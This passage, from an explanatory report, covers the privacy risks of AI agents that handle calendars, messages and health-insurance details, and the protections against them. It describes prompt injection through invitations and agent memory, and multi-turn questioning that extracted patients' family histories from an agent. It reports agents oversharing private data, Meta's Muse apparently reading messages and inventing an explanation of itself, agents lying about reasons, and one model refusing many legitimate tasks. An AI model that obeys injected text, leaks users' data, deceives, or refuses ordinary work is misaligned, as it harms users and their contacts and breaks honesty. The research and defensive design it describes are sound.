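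Another approach is to let the agent read outside text freely, but only in sessions where it can do little harm. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security research firm Trail of Bits, describes how data theft depends on what the agent can do. Injection alone can plant false information in the user's chat. If the agent can also send data out, the attacker can obtain the chat history. If it can fetch private data as well, the attacker can obtain that too. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and outward communication the "lethal trifecta". In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) similarly argue that such agents are insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action and privileged access in a single loop.

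Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. An agent could read the calendar in a session with no internet access and produce only a list of free mornings. In a new session, it could then search for clinics with that list and the name of the insurance plan, but without the calendar. The session-aware gate described earlier applies a looser version of the rule, since it asks the user for approval when the three would combine.

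Many useful errands need all three, though. To answer a friend's dinner invitation, the agent has to read an outsider's message, look at a private calendar and send a reply. Under a strict rule it couldn't do this, and under a looser one it would have to ask the user every time. Keeping the three separate is also harder than it looks. An inbox is private data, but strangers write much of it, so connecting it gives the agent two of the three at once. The same is true of a calendar that accepts invitations from anyone. In the example above, the session that reads the calendar could follow instructions hidden in an invitation, and it is safe only because it can't send anything and passes on nothing but dates and times.

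Memory can later undo the separation between sessions. If an agent saves a note from a hostile page and reads it again next week, the instruction enters a session that has no visible connection with the page. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four research teams demonstrated attacks within ten days in July, including attacks on agents' memory. Separate sessions also do little to prevent harm that requires no private data, such as an unwanted purchase or a deleted calendar.

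An attacker may also bypass the language model. Trail of Bits notes that many browsers with built-in agents are weeks or months behind on security updates, so a malicious page may be able to break into the browser. A filter for injected instructions wouldn't stop this, but using a browser that isn't logged in to the user's bank would limit what the attacker could take.

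## Limiting access to calendars, contacts and messages

Calendar entries can reveal a great deal about the person who keeps them. An entry for an oncology clinic suggests a serious illness, and a call with a recruiter suggests that the user may be about to leave their job. A meeting with a divorce lawyer may be something the user hasn't told their spouse about. An all-day entry marked "Lisbon" shows when a home will be empty. An agent can find a free morning without these details, and it can't leak them if it never receives them.

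Data minimisation means letting an agent see and share only the information its task needs. Many privacy laws already require it, but Kochar and colleagues point out that companies tend to define their purposes broadly, for example as "improving services", and almost any data can serve such a purpose. A user's errand is a much narrower purpose, but users describe errands in ordinary language, so someone has to work out which data "find a time to see Jane" requires.

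### When sharing is appropriate

People share parts of their calendars all the time, so the aim isn't total secrecy. A patient wants the clinic to know about an appointment but may not want their manager to know. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out a theory for such cases called contextual integrity. Under this theory, people keep their privacy when information is shared only in ways that the norms of its original setting allow.

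*AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes each flow of information by five parameters. Suppose a user's colleague Jane wants to arrange a meeting, and the user tells an agent, "send Jane my busy times".

| Parameter | What the user probably means | A change that would break the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user, through the agent | The agent volunteers the times when nobody asked |
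| Recipient | Jane | The agent copies in Jane's whole team |
| Subject | The user | The times include a partner's appointments from a shared calendar |
| Type of information | Hours when the user is busy | The titles of the events |
| Condition of transfer | Jane uses the times to arrange this meeting | Jane passes them on to a recruiter |

Changing any one of these can make a harmless message harmful, so a fixed list of sensitive words wouldn't protect the user. The request specifies only the recipient and the type of information. The agent has to work out the rest, such as which week Jane needs, and it can usually see the event titles as well as the times.

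The theory doesn't specify what the norms are. In some offices everyone can see everyone else's full calendar, but in others it would seem rude to ask a colleague what was on theirs.

### How often agents overshare

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested whether agents respect such norms when nobody is attacking them. Their test, AgentCIBench, gives an agent an everyday request and the contents of six personal apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Each of its 117 scenarios specifies some items that the agent's message must include and others that it must leave out. The agent can see both kinds, and including a single forbidden item counts as a leak.

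In 18 of the scenarios, a forbidden item is next to the right one, like a neighbouring calendar entry. In 75, the request is vague ("summarise my list"), so the agent may send everything. In the other 24, the content would suit one recipient but not the one the user named.

Of the 15 agents, 12 leaked in more than half the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. These four results show how much the agents differed:

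| Model | Completed the task | Leaked | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at completing tasks, but it was also the most likely to leak information. GPT-5.4's leak rate was low mainly because it often refused tasks, and it leaked 32.4% of the time when it attempted them. Claude Opus 4.7 did well without refusing, but it leaked in a third of the scenarios where the forbidden item was next to the right one.

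These rates are useful for comparing the agents but not for estimating how often they leak in everyday use, because the scenarios were chosen to provoke leaks. A search program rewrote ordinary requests, tried them on other models, and favoured versions in which a model completed the task but also disclosed something it shouldn't have.

All of these models now have successors, which may leak much less private information. The latest models cancel the wrong reservation much less often, for example. But the agents that completed more tasks in AgentCIBench did not leak less, so a model's improvement at errands is weak evidence that it protects private information better.

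Goel and Gurevych also had the two Claude models use the apps through their actual screens. Both often ran out of steps before finishing. In the runs where they sent or saved something, Opus 4.7 leaked information in 6 of 14 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. In one run, the user said that Nora wanted a status update and asked Opus 4.7 to send her the remaining items on the to-do list. It sent all 12, including those about the vet, the plumber and the dry-cleaner. This is arguably what the user asked for, and it is a leak only if one assumes that Nora is a colleague whom the personal errands don't concern.

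Wang and Zhang ran 389 privacy-sensitive tasks in working email, calendar, chat and social media software. Without any protection, five models leaked private information in 46.8% of tasks on average, with rates ranging from 33.4% for GPT-5.4 to 58.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Three language models judged what counted as a leak, and no human has yet checked their judgments.

Wang and Zhang also found that about 79% of the protected facts appeared in something the agent opened. So even an agent that writes a discreet message to Jane has usually passed private details to the company that runs it.

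### Limits that the calendar can enforce

The most reliable limits apply before any data reaches the agent, so they work even if the agent makes a mistake or an attacker has hijacked it.

A *free/busy view* shows blocks of time without titles, places or guests. This is all an agent needs to send Jane the busy times or choose a dental slot, and it keeps the text of strangers' invitations away from the model. Google Calendar lets people share a calendar this way, and Google has a similar permission for software. But the agent's maker decides which permissions to request, and an agent that requests full access to events also gets the titles. Before connecting the account, Google shows users a consent screen with the permissions the agent is requesting.

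If the agent requires full access, the user can create a second Google account, share only free/busy times from the main calendar with it, and connect the agent to that account. This takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on the agent's settings.

Even a calendar that shows only busy times reveals something about its owner. A blocked hour every Thursday afternoon could be therapy, and two blocked weeks in August are probably a holiday. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents disclose when they negotiate meeting times. Five agents, each with a private calendar of 16 slots, arranged five meetings one after another, and three agents attended each meeting. Every existing entry had a private description and a penalty for moving it.

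Across 90 tasks and seven models, the researchers found no leaks of the private descriptions. This is encouraging, but the agents had been told not to share such details, and none of the other agents was trying to extract them. The agents did reveal when their users were busy. The researchers measured this by asking every agent after each meeting how its beliefs about the other calendars had changed. On this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed roughly four times as much as Llama 4 Maverick.

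An agent that discloses less can also produce worse schedules. GPT-5.4 Mini disclosed little, partly because it rarely mentioned how inconvenient a slot was (6.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the other models). It had the most needless rescheduling in tasks where some entries were more inconvenient to move than others. An agent that sees only busy blocks has the same problem, since it can't tell a haircut from a cardiology appointment. This doesn't matter for a simple booking, but a user who wants an afternoon cleared has to tell the agent which commitments can move.

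A user can also show the agent one calendar instead of all of them. They might keep medical and legal appointments in a private calendar and dinners and errands in another, and share the details of only the second. To avoid double-booking the user, the agent also needs to see which times are busy in the private calendar, but not why. Google's usual permissions for reading events cover every calendar in an account, so this arrangement may need a second account.

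A separate email address for errands can receive booking confirmations without exposing years of correspondence to the agent. Since 2024, iPhones have let users share selected contacts with an app instead of the whole address book. For a single errand, it is simpler to type in the one phone number the agent needs.

An agent can also have *write access without read access*. Since 2023, iPhone apps have been able to request permission to add calendar events without seeing the existing ones. This hides more than a free/busy view, but it suits only the last step of a booking, because the agent can't check for clashes or correct an entry it got wrong. The option applies to apps on the phone, so an agent that connects to the calendar company's servers may not have it. For email, letting an agent send but not read protects the user's existing messages, but doesn't stop the agent from sending a bad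 one.

### Filters

When an agent needs more than the user's busy times for an errand, a filter can limit which other data it receives. AirGapAgent, which Kochar and colleagues cite as an early example, uses a separate component to restrict the agent to the data its task requires. If the user asks the agent to book lunch near Thursday's last meeting, such a filter could pass on the meeting's location and end time but leave out its title and guests.

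*MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for web pages that runs on the user's own device. The filter scores each element of a page from 0 to 10 for sensitivity and for necessity to the task. It removes elements that score below 1 for necessity. If a remaining element scores 5 or more for sensitivity, the filter replaces the private details with a placeholder. It passes on everything else unchanged. For example, if a login code pops up in a notification while the user is replying to an email, the code never leaves the device.

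The researchers tested the filter on 662 pairs of a page and a task, with secrets planted in shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages. It reduced the leakage of sensitive, irrelevant content to 10.1% of the unfiltered level, while keeping 94.9% of the elements the tasks needed. When general-purpose language models did the scoring instead, leakage was 19.4% to 31.2%, and the largest model leaked the most. These results may not hold for calendars. A calendar's fixed fields should make filtering easier, but the user may be the only one who knows whether "lunch with Sam" matters to the errand.

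A filter that removes private details from an agent's messages has to take the task into account. Goel and Gurevych tested one that edited finished messages without any information about the task. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but task completion fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter also removed details the recipient needed.

Wang and Zhang's filter does better because it follows the whole errand. It first lists the facts that the agent reads, with the five parameters for each. Before the agent sends anything, the filter leaves each fact as it is, makes it vaguer or removes it. This cut the leak rate from 46.8% to 17.8% and barely changed how helpful the messages were. Most of the remaining leaks were facts that the first step had failed to list. Because the filter acts only on outgoing messages, the agent still read 74% of the protected facts, down from 79%. Jane therefore learns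 less, but the company running the agent learns nearly as much as before.

### Expiry and instructions

Setting an expiry date on an agent's access stops it from reading new entries after the errand is over. Without an expiry date, users have to remember to disconnect the account themselves. If a user adds 20 entries a week, a connection left open for a year exposes about 1,000 new entries. But an agent could still copy ten years of old entries in a single hour of access, so an expiry date is most useful together with a date range, such as the next two weeks.

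Instructions are the weakest limit, because the agent still has access to the data and only its own judgement stops it from sharing them. Evidence of their effectiveness is mixed. Goel and Gurevych tested three instructions on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The first told the agent to read only the fields the task required, the second gave it a short checklist based on contextual integrity, and the third made it write down who the recipient was and what was appropriate to share with them before drafting the message. Among runs where the agents attempted the task, the leak rate fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%. The agents also completed more tasks, perhaps because thinking about the recipient helped them include the right items.

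Instructions helped much less in Wang and Zhang's tests. A general reminder about privacy reduced leaks only from 46.8% to 43.0%. More specific rules brought the average to about 41%, while enforcing the same rules with the filter brought it to about 22%. Goel and Gurevych may have seen a larger effect because their agent received all the data at once and wrote a single message, whereas Wang and Zhang's agents had to search through several apps first. An instruction may have less effect after many steps. This is only a guess, because the two tests also used different tasks and judges.

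A sentence such as "share only the times, and nothing about what the events are" is still worth adding, since it takes little effort. But Jane may write back to ask what is happening on Thursday. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 792 situations in which someone asks two natural follow-up questions. A language model then tried to guess the private detail from the conversation. The follow-up questions raised the share of exact guesses by 11.8 percentage points when agents had given a vague answer, such as "a personal matter", and by 8.3 points when they had left the subject out.

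Agents that gave a false but plausible reason held up best, with a rise of 3.9 points. The researchers call this pseudonymisation, but an agent that does it in a message to a friend or an employer is lying in the user's name. Most users would probably prefer the agent to settle the time and let them answer any questions about the reason.

### Permissions that reach further than expected

A user can also misjudge what a permission covers. In September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., was messaging his podcast co-host about the new iPhones when Meta's Muse suggested turning the conversation into a column and also mentioned a message from his editor. Aten had not asked for this and remembered refusing Muse access to his messages, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent*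 (2026) also claims that Muse uploaded past messages to Meta's cloud.

Meta denies that Muse read the messages without Aten's consent, and some technical evidence supports the denial. The developer Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, wrote a program that tried to open the Messages database on a Mac. The operating system blocked it because Reece had not granted "Full Disk Access". Trying to reach the database through another app produced a prompt that Aten would probably have noticed. Reece is fairly confident that Muse doesn't read this database without permission, but thinks it would be very hard to establish what happened. Aten may have granted access without realising what it covered.

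Asking the agent didn't help, because Muse apparently invented its first explanation. Users should check the permissions on the device instead.

In November, Reuters reported a clearer case, in which Muse had reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service (Ma, 2026, *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*). Muse could read Signal messages on Android phones and Macs without connecting directly to the app (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions*). On Android, it needed only permission to read notifications, which often contain the text of a new message.

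Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) adds that an iPhone blocked the same requests and that Apple has since restricted the method that worked on Macs. Signal's encryption protects messages on their way between phones, but once a message is displayed, any program that can read the screen or the notifications can read it. The tests don't suggest that Muse broke the encryption.

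Meta replied that the incidents were isolated and that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. Even if that is true, users may be surprised, because a permission to read notifications doesn't mention that these can include Signal messages. Users can protect themselves by refusing an agent access to notifications or by setting private apps to hide message text in notifications.

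Some of the reported problems are beyond a user's control. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reports that the internal posts Reuters saw also describe Muse sending people chats that seemed to be meant for someone else. Employees worried that it was mixing up accounts. If so, a user's messages could reach a stranger even if the user had chosen every setting correctly.

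### People who never agreed

The employee's sister had chosen an encrypted app and given Muse no permission. Her message reached Meta's agent because of a setting on someone else's phone. In terms of contextual integrity, the agent added a recipient she had no reason to expect. Address books raise the same problem because they hold other people's phone numbers, birthdays and home addresses, and sometimes notes about them.

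Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Muse's memory could draw on information about its users' friends, family and contacts, who have no way to opt out. These people can't solve the problem by being careful themselves. If one person in ten lets an agent read their messages, and their choices are independent, there is about a 61% chance that at least one of the nine other people in a group chat does so.

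The person who connects the agent can leave out group chats and the address book, and share only the messages needed for an errand. To answer a dinner invitation, for example, the agent needs the invitation and the user's free evenings, but not the friend's earlier messages about a divorce. The user could also ask close friends before connecting a messaging account, although few are likely to.

### What remains after access ends

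Disconnecting a calendar stops the agent from making new requests to it, but entries the agent has already read may remain in the record of the errand, in the agent's memory and in the company's logs.

An agent can also keep conclusions it drew from the data after the data is deleted. If it has seen several oncology appointments, it might save a note that its user is having cancer treatment. Deleting the appointments from the calendar wouldn't delete the note, and the agent could still use it months later when it suggests a holiday or drafts a message to an employer.

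In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues audited the documented privacy controls of 30 AI products and found that some keep even "temporary" conversations for a day or more. Perplexity keeps incognito threads for 24 hours, Gemini keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, and Claude keeps incognito chats for 30 days. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days but may keep them longer to meet legal obligations. These periods apply to chats rather than connected calendars, but a calendar entry an agent reads can become part of a chat.

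Employees or contractors may also see the data while the company holds it. Only 6 of the 30 products had a documented way to opt out of this review. Users often can't tell what happens by default, because the companies documented the default for only 40% of the settings and actions that Kochar and colleagues found. The audit covered what companies promise and didn't test whether the controls work.

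A user who wants to stop using an agent should first disconnect the accounts, so that it can't read the same data again, and then delete its saved memories and past conversations. The user should also check the list of connected apps at Google or Apple, and the permissions on each phone and computer, because deleting the agent's app may leave its access to an online account in place.

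## Limiting access to health-insurance and medical details

An agent can choose a free morning from a calendar that shows only busy hours, but to book a dentist it has to tell the clinic who is coming, roughly why, and which insurer will pay. The clinic doesn't need a medical history to schedule the appointment, and the agent can hold back the most sensitive details until the booking is nearly complete.

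### What each step of the booking needs

An agent needs only the name of the patient's insurance plan to look for an "in network" clinic, which is one that has agreed prices with the insurer. Patients usually pay more at other clinics. The clinic needs the member number, which identifies the patient to the insurer, later, when it checks what the plan will cover.

| Detail | Step that needs it | Who receives it | When to release it |
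|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer and plan name | Finding a clinic in the network | A directory or booking service | At the start |
| Short reason, such as "check-up" | Choosing a slot of the right length | The clinics whose slots the agent compares | During the search |
| Name and phone number | Reserving the slot | The chosen clinic | When booking |
| Member number and date of birth | Checking cover | The chosen clinic or the insurer | After the user has approved the clinic and slot |
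| Medicines and allergies | Treating the patient safely | The dentist | Before or at the visit, from the user |
| Diagnoses, claims history, portal password | None | Nobody | Never |

If the agent asks four clinics whether they accept the patient's insurance plan, it can give them the plan's name at little risk, because thousands of people share the same plan. Some names reveal more, since certain plans cover only one employer's staff or people on low incomes. If the agent also sends the patient's member number and date of birth, the three clinics the patient doesn't choose will have those details too.

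A short reason for a visit occasionally leaves out something the clinic needs to know to schedule it. For example, a heart patient who needs a dentist's clearance before surgery has to say so, or the clinic may offer a routine slot after the operation date. The user can tell the agent this in one sentence, without giving it access to the cardiologist's notes.

A claims history lists the treatments an insurer has paid for, so it can reveal a pregnancy or a stay in an addiction clinic. Many booking forms have a box with a heading such as "Anything else we should know?", and an agent that has read the claims history might put part of it there.

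### Why a leak is hard to repair

A thief who has someone's member number, name and date of birth may be able to commit medical identity fraud by getting treatment or prescriptions at someone else's expense, or by billing the insurer for care that nobody received. The victim may face unfamiliar bills, or false claims may use up the plan's yearly allowance. The thief's blood group or allergies can also end up in the victim's medical record, where they could mislead a doctor.

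Official figures only partly show how common medical identity theft is. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, counts identity-theft complaints, including those involving medical services. But people who never discover the fraud don't complain, and those who do complain often can't say where the thief got their insurance number. The counts therefore can't show how likely a leaked number is to lead to fraud.

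Exposed health-insurance details are harder to deal with than an exposed payment card number, which the bank cancels within minutes and replaces with a new card within days. An insurer can also issue a new member number, and so can Medicare, the federal insurance for older people. But the patient then has to give the new number to every clinic and pharmacy, dispute false claims one at a time, and ask each provider to correct its records. The patient's date of birth stays the same for life, and a disclosed medical condition can't be made secret again.

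Even a small risk can justify withholding the insurance number. Suppose each copy has a one-in-10,000 chance of reaching a thief, and the resulting fraud costs the patient $5,000 in money and trouble (both figures are illustrative). The average loss is then 50 cents per copy, or $1.50 if the number is sent unnecessarily to three clinics.

### Drawing out more than the task requires

An agent that has been told clearly which information is private can still reveal it if someone keeps asking. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025), also known as *Beyond Jailbreaking*, measured how often this happens by having one language model question another for up to 100 turns. In one task, the agent represented a hospital and answered a verifier's questions so that an insurer could approve a claim. In the other, it used a job candidate's calendar to arrange an interview.

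The agent had the whole medical record or calendar, with each item labeled as appropriate or inappropriate to share. The questioner, a second model, knew the task but not the secret. It wrote a plan before each message and revised it after each answer. A third model, which knew the secret, checked after every turn whether the agent had revealed it.

In one conversation, the agent first told the questioner that the record showed no family history of coronary disease. When the questioner then mentioned new guidelines under which insurers sometimes ask for "hereditary markers", the agent disclosed an early fatal heart attack on the mother's side. The question probably worked because it sounded like part of the paperwork.

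The researchers tested two kinds of questioner, one that worked through a list of sub-goals and one that planned only its next move. The first extracted the family history of 65% of patients, and the second 75%. An older method that asked isolated questions succeeded with 15%, and an earlier multi-turn method with 55%. In the interview task, both older methods failed completely, while the new questioners uncovered confidential meetings for 35% to 45% of candidates and other job interviews for 55%.

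On the family-history test, the questioner's success rate rose from 55% with a model of 8 billion parameters to 90% with a more capable model of 70 billion.

Agents can also reveal secrets indirectly. One agent never named a patient's depression but mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant. When the questioner had to infer patients' mental-health conditions, it was correct and highly confident for 70% of them. It also guessed conditions for patients who had none, so a long conversation could lead an insurer to wrongly suspect a condition.

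Das and colleagues used 20 people per test, so 75% means 15 patients. Their agent ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from 2024, and current models would probably resist better. But the agent could reveal the mother's family history only because it had the record. A booking agent that has only a plan name, a member number and the words "dental check-up" can reveal very little else.

The audit also suggests limiting how long an agent talks before it hands the conversation to its user. Honest questioners finished both tasks in two to five turns without causing a leak, whereas most successful attacks took ten to twenty. A limit of six exchanges would still let the agent complete most ordinary errands, but it wouldn't stop every attack, because the questioner that planned one move at a time was most dangerous near the start.

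### Detecting the attempt

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a slow extraction, because each question looks harmless. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, therefore monitored the model's internal state, which consists of long lists of numbers called activations. They recorded how the activations changed from turn to turn in hostile and harmless conversations, and fitted a direction *w* that separates the two. Their filter then adds up the movement in that direction:

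*C(t) = Σ [a(k) − a(k − 1)] · w*, summed over the turns *k* = 1 to *t*.

Here *a(k)* is the activation after turn *k*. When the total passes a threshold, the filter stops the agent from replying. Several innocent-looking questions can therefore trigger the filter together, even if none would alone.

NeuroFilter caught every multi-turn attack in the insurance task. Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose safety filter, missed 65% of them and flagged every harmless conversation. A set of "firewalls" built from language models missed 2.5% but removed details that the verifier needed, so the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks.

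Das and Fioretto give NeuroFilter's false-alarm rate as 0.05%. That can't be right as stated, because the test included at most 40 harmless conversations, so a single false alarm would have been at least 2.5%. The test also had so few hostile conversations that the filter could have caught them all even with a true miss rate of about 7%. However, the filter adds less than a tenth of a millisecond per turn, compared with nearly three seconds for the firewalls.

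Users can't install this defence themselves, because it needs access to the model's activations. The company running the model could, but it would need to train the filter for many contexts, since the activation direction that indicates a privacy violation differs between them.

Developers can also train the model itself. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, rewarded models for reasoning about which details suit the context, using about 700 synthetic examples. The models disclosed much less inappropriate information and remained about as useful, and the improvement carried over to a separate test with human labels. That test doesn't include someone who repeatedly asks for information, so it doesn't show how the trained models would perform in Das and colleagues' audit.

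### When US law protects the data

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), the main US health-privacy law, applies to insurers, most clinics and hospitals, and the "business associates" that handle patient data for them. It therefore protects a member number on a clinic's computer, but generally not the same number in the memory of an agent the patient chose.

The same AI company can offer services that HIPAA covers and services that it normally doesn't. In September, OpenAI released tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). A company that processes records for a hospital like this would normally be a business associate under HIPAA. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service, works for the patient and normally falls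 outside HIPAA. A Houston Methodist physician explains what patients should weigh before they share records with such tools (Benton, 2026, *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*).

HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard, a form of data minimisation, requires clinics and insurers to make reasonable efforts to use, request and disclose only the information needed for a given purpose. But the standard doesn't apply when a clinic gives patients their own information. If a patient asks for the whole record through an app, the clinic has no duty to trim it to what a dental booking requires, so the patient has to do that.

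A new federal rule will make it easier to obtain the whole record. Clinics and insurers will have to supply an electronic copy through a "personal health application" if they can readily do so, and must not charge for it (Hellman, 2026, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*). They will have 15 days to answer a request instead of 30, with one possible extension. The rule takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the congressional audit office. Organisations must comply by July 19 that year.

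*HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the definition of a personal health application includes consumer-directed apps that covered organisations and their business associates don't manage. The rule will therefore help patients move records out of HIPAA's protection. This is reasonable for a patient who needs the records in one place, but the patient should know that HIPAA doesn't protect the data once it is in such an app.

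The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) covers part of the gap. It requires companies that keep personal health records outside HIPAA to report a breach to the affected people, the FTC and sometimes the media. According to Carlton Fields' *4 tips for health tech apps*, the 2024 version explicitly covers apps and websites that track conditions or treatment. ChatGPT Health seems to fit this description. It is less clear whether the rule also covers a general agent that types a member number into one form.

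The FTC's *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021) treated an app's disclosure of health information without the user's authorisation as a breach, even if no hacker was involved. An agent that volunteers a diagnosis to a clinic could therefore trigger the duty to notify, although its maker might argue that the user had authorised the message through a broad standing permission. The commission withdrew the statement in the second half of 2026 because the 2024 rule had superseded it, as its *Rescission of Policy Statement* explains. The rule remains in force, but a notice only tells the user about a leak after it has happened.

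States add their own laws. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, requires consent to collect health data that isn't needed for a service the consumer requested, and lets individuals sue. Nevada has a similar law that only the state can enforce. HHS, the US health department, lists at least six sets of federal rules that may apply to health apps, and *Who oversees digital health?* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how state rules add to this divided federal oversight. A user would struggle to find out which protections apply to one booking.

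### How European law differs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly any company that handles personal data, including an agent's maker that works for the patient rather than the clinic. Companies may process health data only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. The regulation's preamble defines this category broadly, including information from registering for care and numbers that identify a person for health purposes, so an insurance member number may well qualify. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even for medicines that need no prescription.

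The GDPR's data minimisation requirement applies directly to the agent's maker, even after the user consents. If an EU user clicks "allow" on a whole medical record, that doesn't automatically make it lawful for an agent to read everything in order to book a check-up. The GDPR also normally requires companies to report a breach to a regulator within 72 hours if it puts people at risk, while the FTC's rule allows up to 60 days to notify the people affected.

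These rights are stronger on paper than those of a US patient using a consumer agent, although they can't undo a disclosure.

### Four ways to give an agent access

Since July 2026, all US users have been able to connect medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT Health, and OpenAI extended the service to its personal agents on November 19, according to *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (Austria, 2026). The service can make health suggestions without a new question from the user. The testing company Function offers a connector that brings more than 160 lab results and clinicians' notes into ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, according to *Function Launches Health Data Connector for ChatGPT, Claude, and Perplexity* (Pennic, 2026).

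These services suit questions about health, but they supply far more than a booking needs. For the booking itself, a user has roughly four options:

| Method | What the agent can see | What it can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full login to a patient portal | Results, messages, bills, sometimes a child's record | Nearly everything the patient can do there | A hijack exposes all of it |
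| Permission to read part of a record | The categories that the patient approves | Usually read only | Categories can be broad, and copies remain |
| A connection to a booking service | Openings, cover and sometimes costs | Book appointments | Works only with participating clinics |
| The user enters insurance details at the end | The plan name and the chosen slot | Everything before the final form | The user has to be available |

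A patient portal is a clinic's or insurer's website for its patients. Giving an agent the login is the simplest way to let it use the portal, but the worst for privacy, because the portal can't distinguish the agent from the patient. Even if separate software hides the password from the agent, as Muse's does, a logged-in agent can read a biopsy result while looking for the "book" button.

With a record-sharing permission, the patient might let the agent see medicines and allergies but not clinical notes. The record system enforces this limit. But a category such as "medications" can still reveal a psychiatric condition, as the sertraline example shows, and a user usually can't share one prescription while hiding another.

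In December, Muse gained a connection of the third kind, which lets it book through Zocdoc, a US appointment service that puts confirmed appointments directly on clinics' calendars. For some insurers, Muse can also verify cover and check the remaining deductible, the amount the patient must still pay before the insurer contributes. Pennic (2026) reports in *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta’s Muse* that the service covers more than 200,000 providers and 10,000 insurance plans. An agent can use such a connection to check whether a clinic takes a patient's plan without opening the patient's record, although the cover check presumably still needs the member's details.

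Zocdoc reports that bookings by AI agents have doubled about every 12 days since early September. At that rate, they would grow well over a hundredfold in three months, presumably from a tiny base. Other parts of the industry are more cautious. Zocdoc's chief executive calls opening the service to agents a "contrarian move" (Hughes, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*, 2026). Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer argues that health systems must either block patients' agents or build their own (Bruce, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, 2026).

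Using a clinic's own agent involves little extra disclosure because the agent already works with the clinic's data, but it won't compare that clinic with a cheaper one. Oracle's patient portal already has an assistant that schedules appointments in ordinary language (Pennic, 2026, *Oracle Health Launches EHR-Integrated AI Assistant for Plain-Language Records*), and Amazon's cloud division sells agents that answer clinics' phones (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*).

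Users share the least with an agent when they enter their insurance details themselves, on their own device. If the user types the member number into the agent's cloud browser, the agent's software may be able to read it. It is safer for the agent to send a link to the half-finished booking, which the user opens on their own phone. Some sites can't transfer a booking this way, and a slot held for five minutes may expire while the user is in a meeting. In those cases, the user can book without the number and give it to the clinic by phone, which may still leave time to check cover before the visit.

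### When wider access is worth it

Withholding too much insurance information can also cost the patient money. One insurer may run several networks under similar names, so a search by plan name can return a clinic outside the patient's network. Federal law protects US patients from some surprise bills, mainly for emergencies and treatment at in-network hospitals, but it generally doesn't protect people who choose an out-of-network dentist. If the search is wrong one time in ten and the mistake costs $150, the expected loss is $15 per booking. Giving one clinic the member number to check cover would prevent most of that loss, and would add an expected loss of 50 cents under the earlier assumptions. These figures are also illustrative, but they would have to be far off to change the conclusion.

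Medical context can also keep an agent from booking the wrong appointment. Vatanparvar and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that notices a possible medication interaction and arranges an urgent telehealth visit instead of booking what the patient asked for. Replacing a wrong appointment can be slow. Kayser cites a 2025 survey in which patients in US cities waited an average of 23.5 days for a routine physical with a family doctor.

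The case for giving an agent access to medical records is strongest for people with complicated care. Kristen Valdes, who runs a health-data company, has had to use more than 40 patient portals for a daughter with a rare disease, according to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026). Valdes also says that systems once failed to share a relevant contraindication (a reason to avoid a treatment). Valdes's company benefits from wider sharing, and nobody has independently reviewed the incident, but the burden is plausible. Requiring such a parent to enter every detail by hand would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

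Connected records can still be incomplete, and Austria warns that health suggestions based on incomplete records can sound complete. An agent that sees only one hospital's medication list may miss a drug conflict because another hospital prescribed one of the drugs.

A patient with one or two conditions can get much of the benefit of sharing full records by giving the agent a short list of medicines and allergies, which the patient can check for gaps. A parent who manages 40 patient portals has good reason to connect whole records, but giving the agent read-only access would still be much safer than giving it 40 passwords.

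## Limiting access to money, and liability for wrong purchases

Money is easier to protect than a medical record because a user can set a limit in advance on how much an agent can spend. As with calendar access, the limit is most reliable when something other than the agent enforces it, in this case a bank, wallet or shop.

### Five ways to let an agent pay

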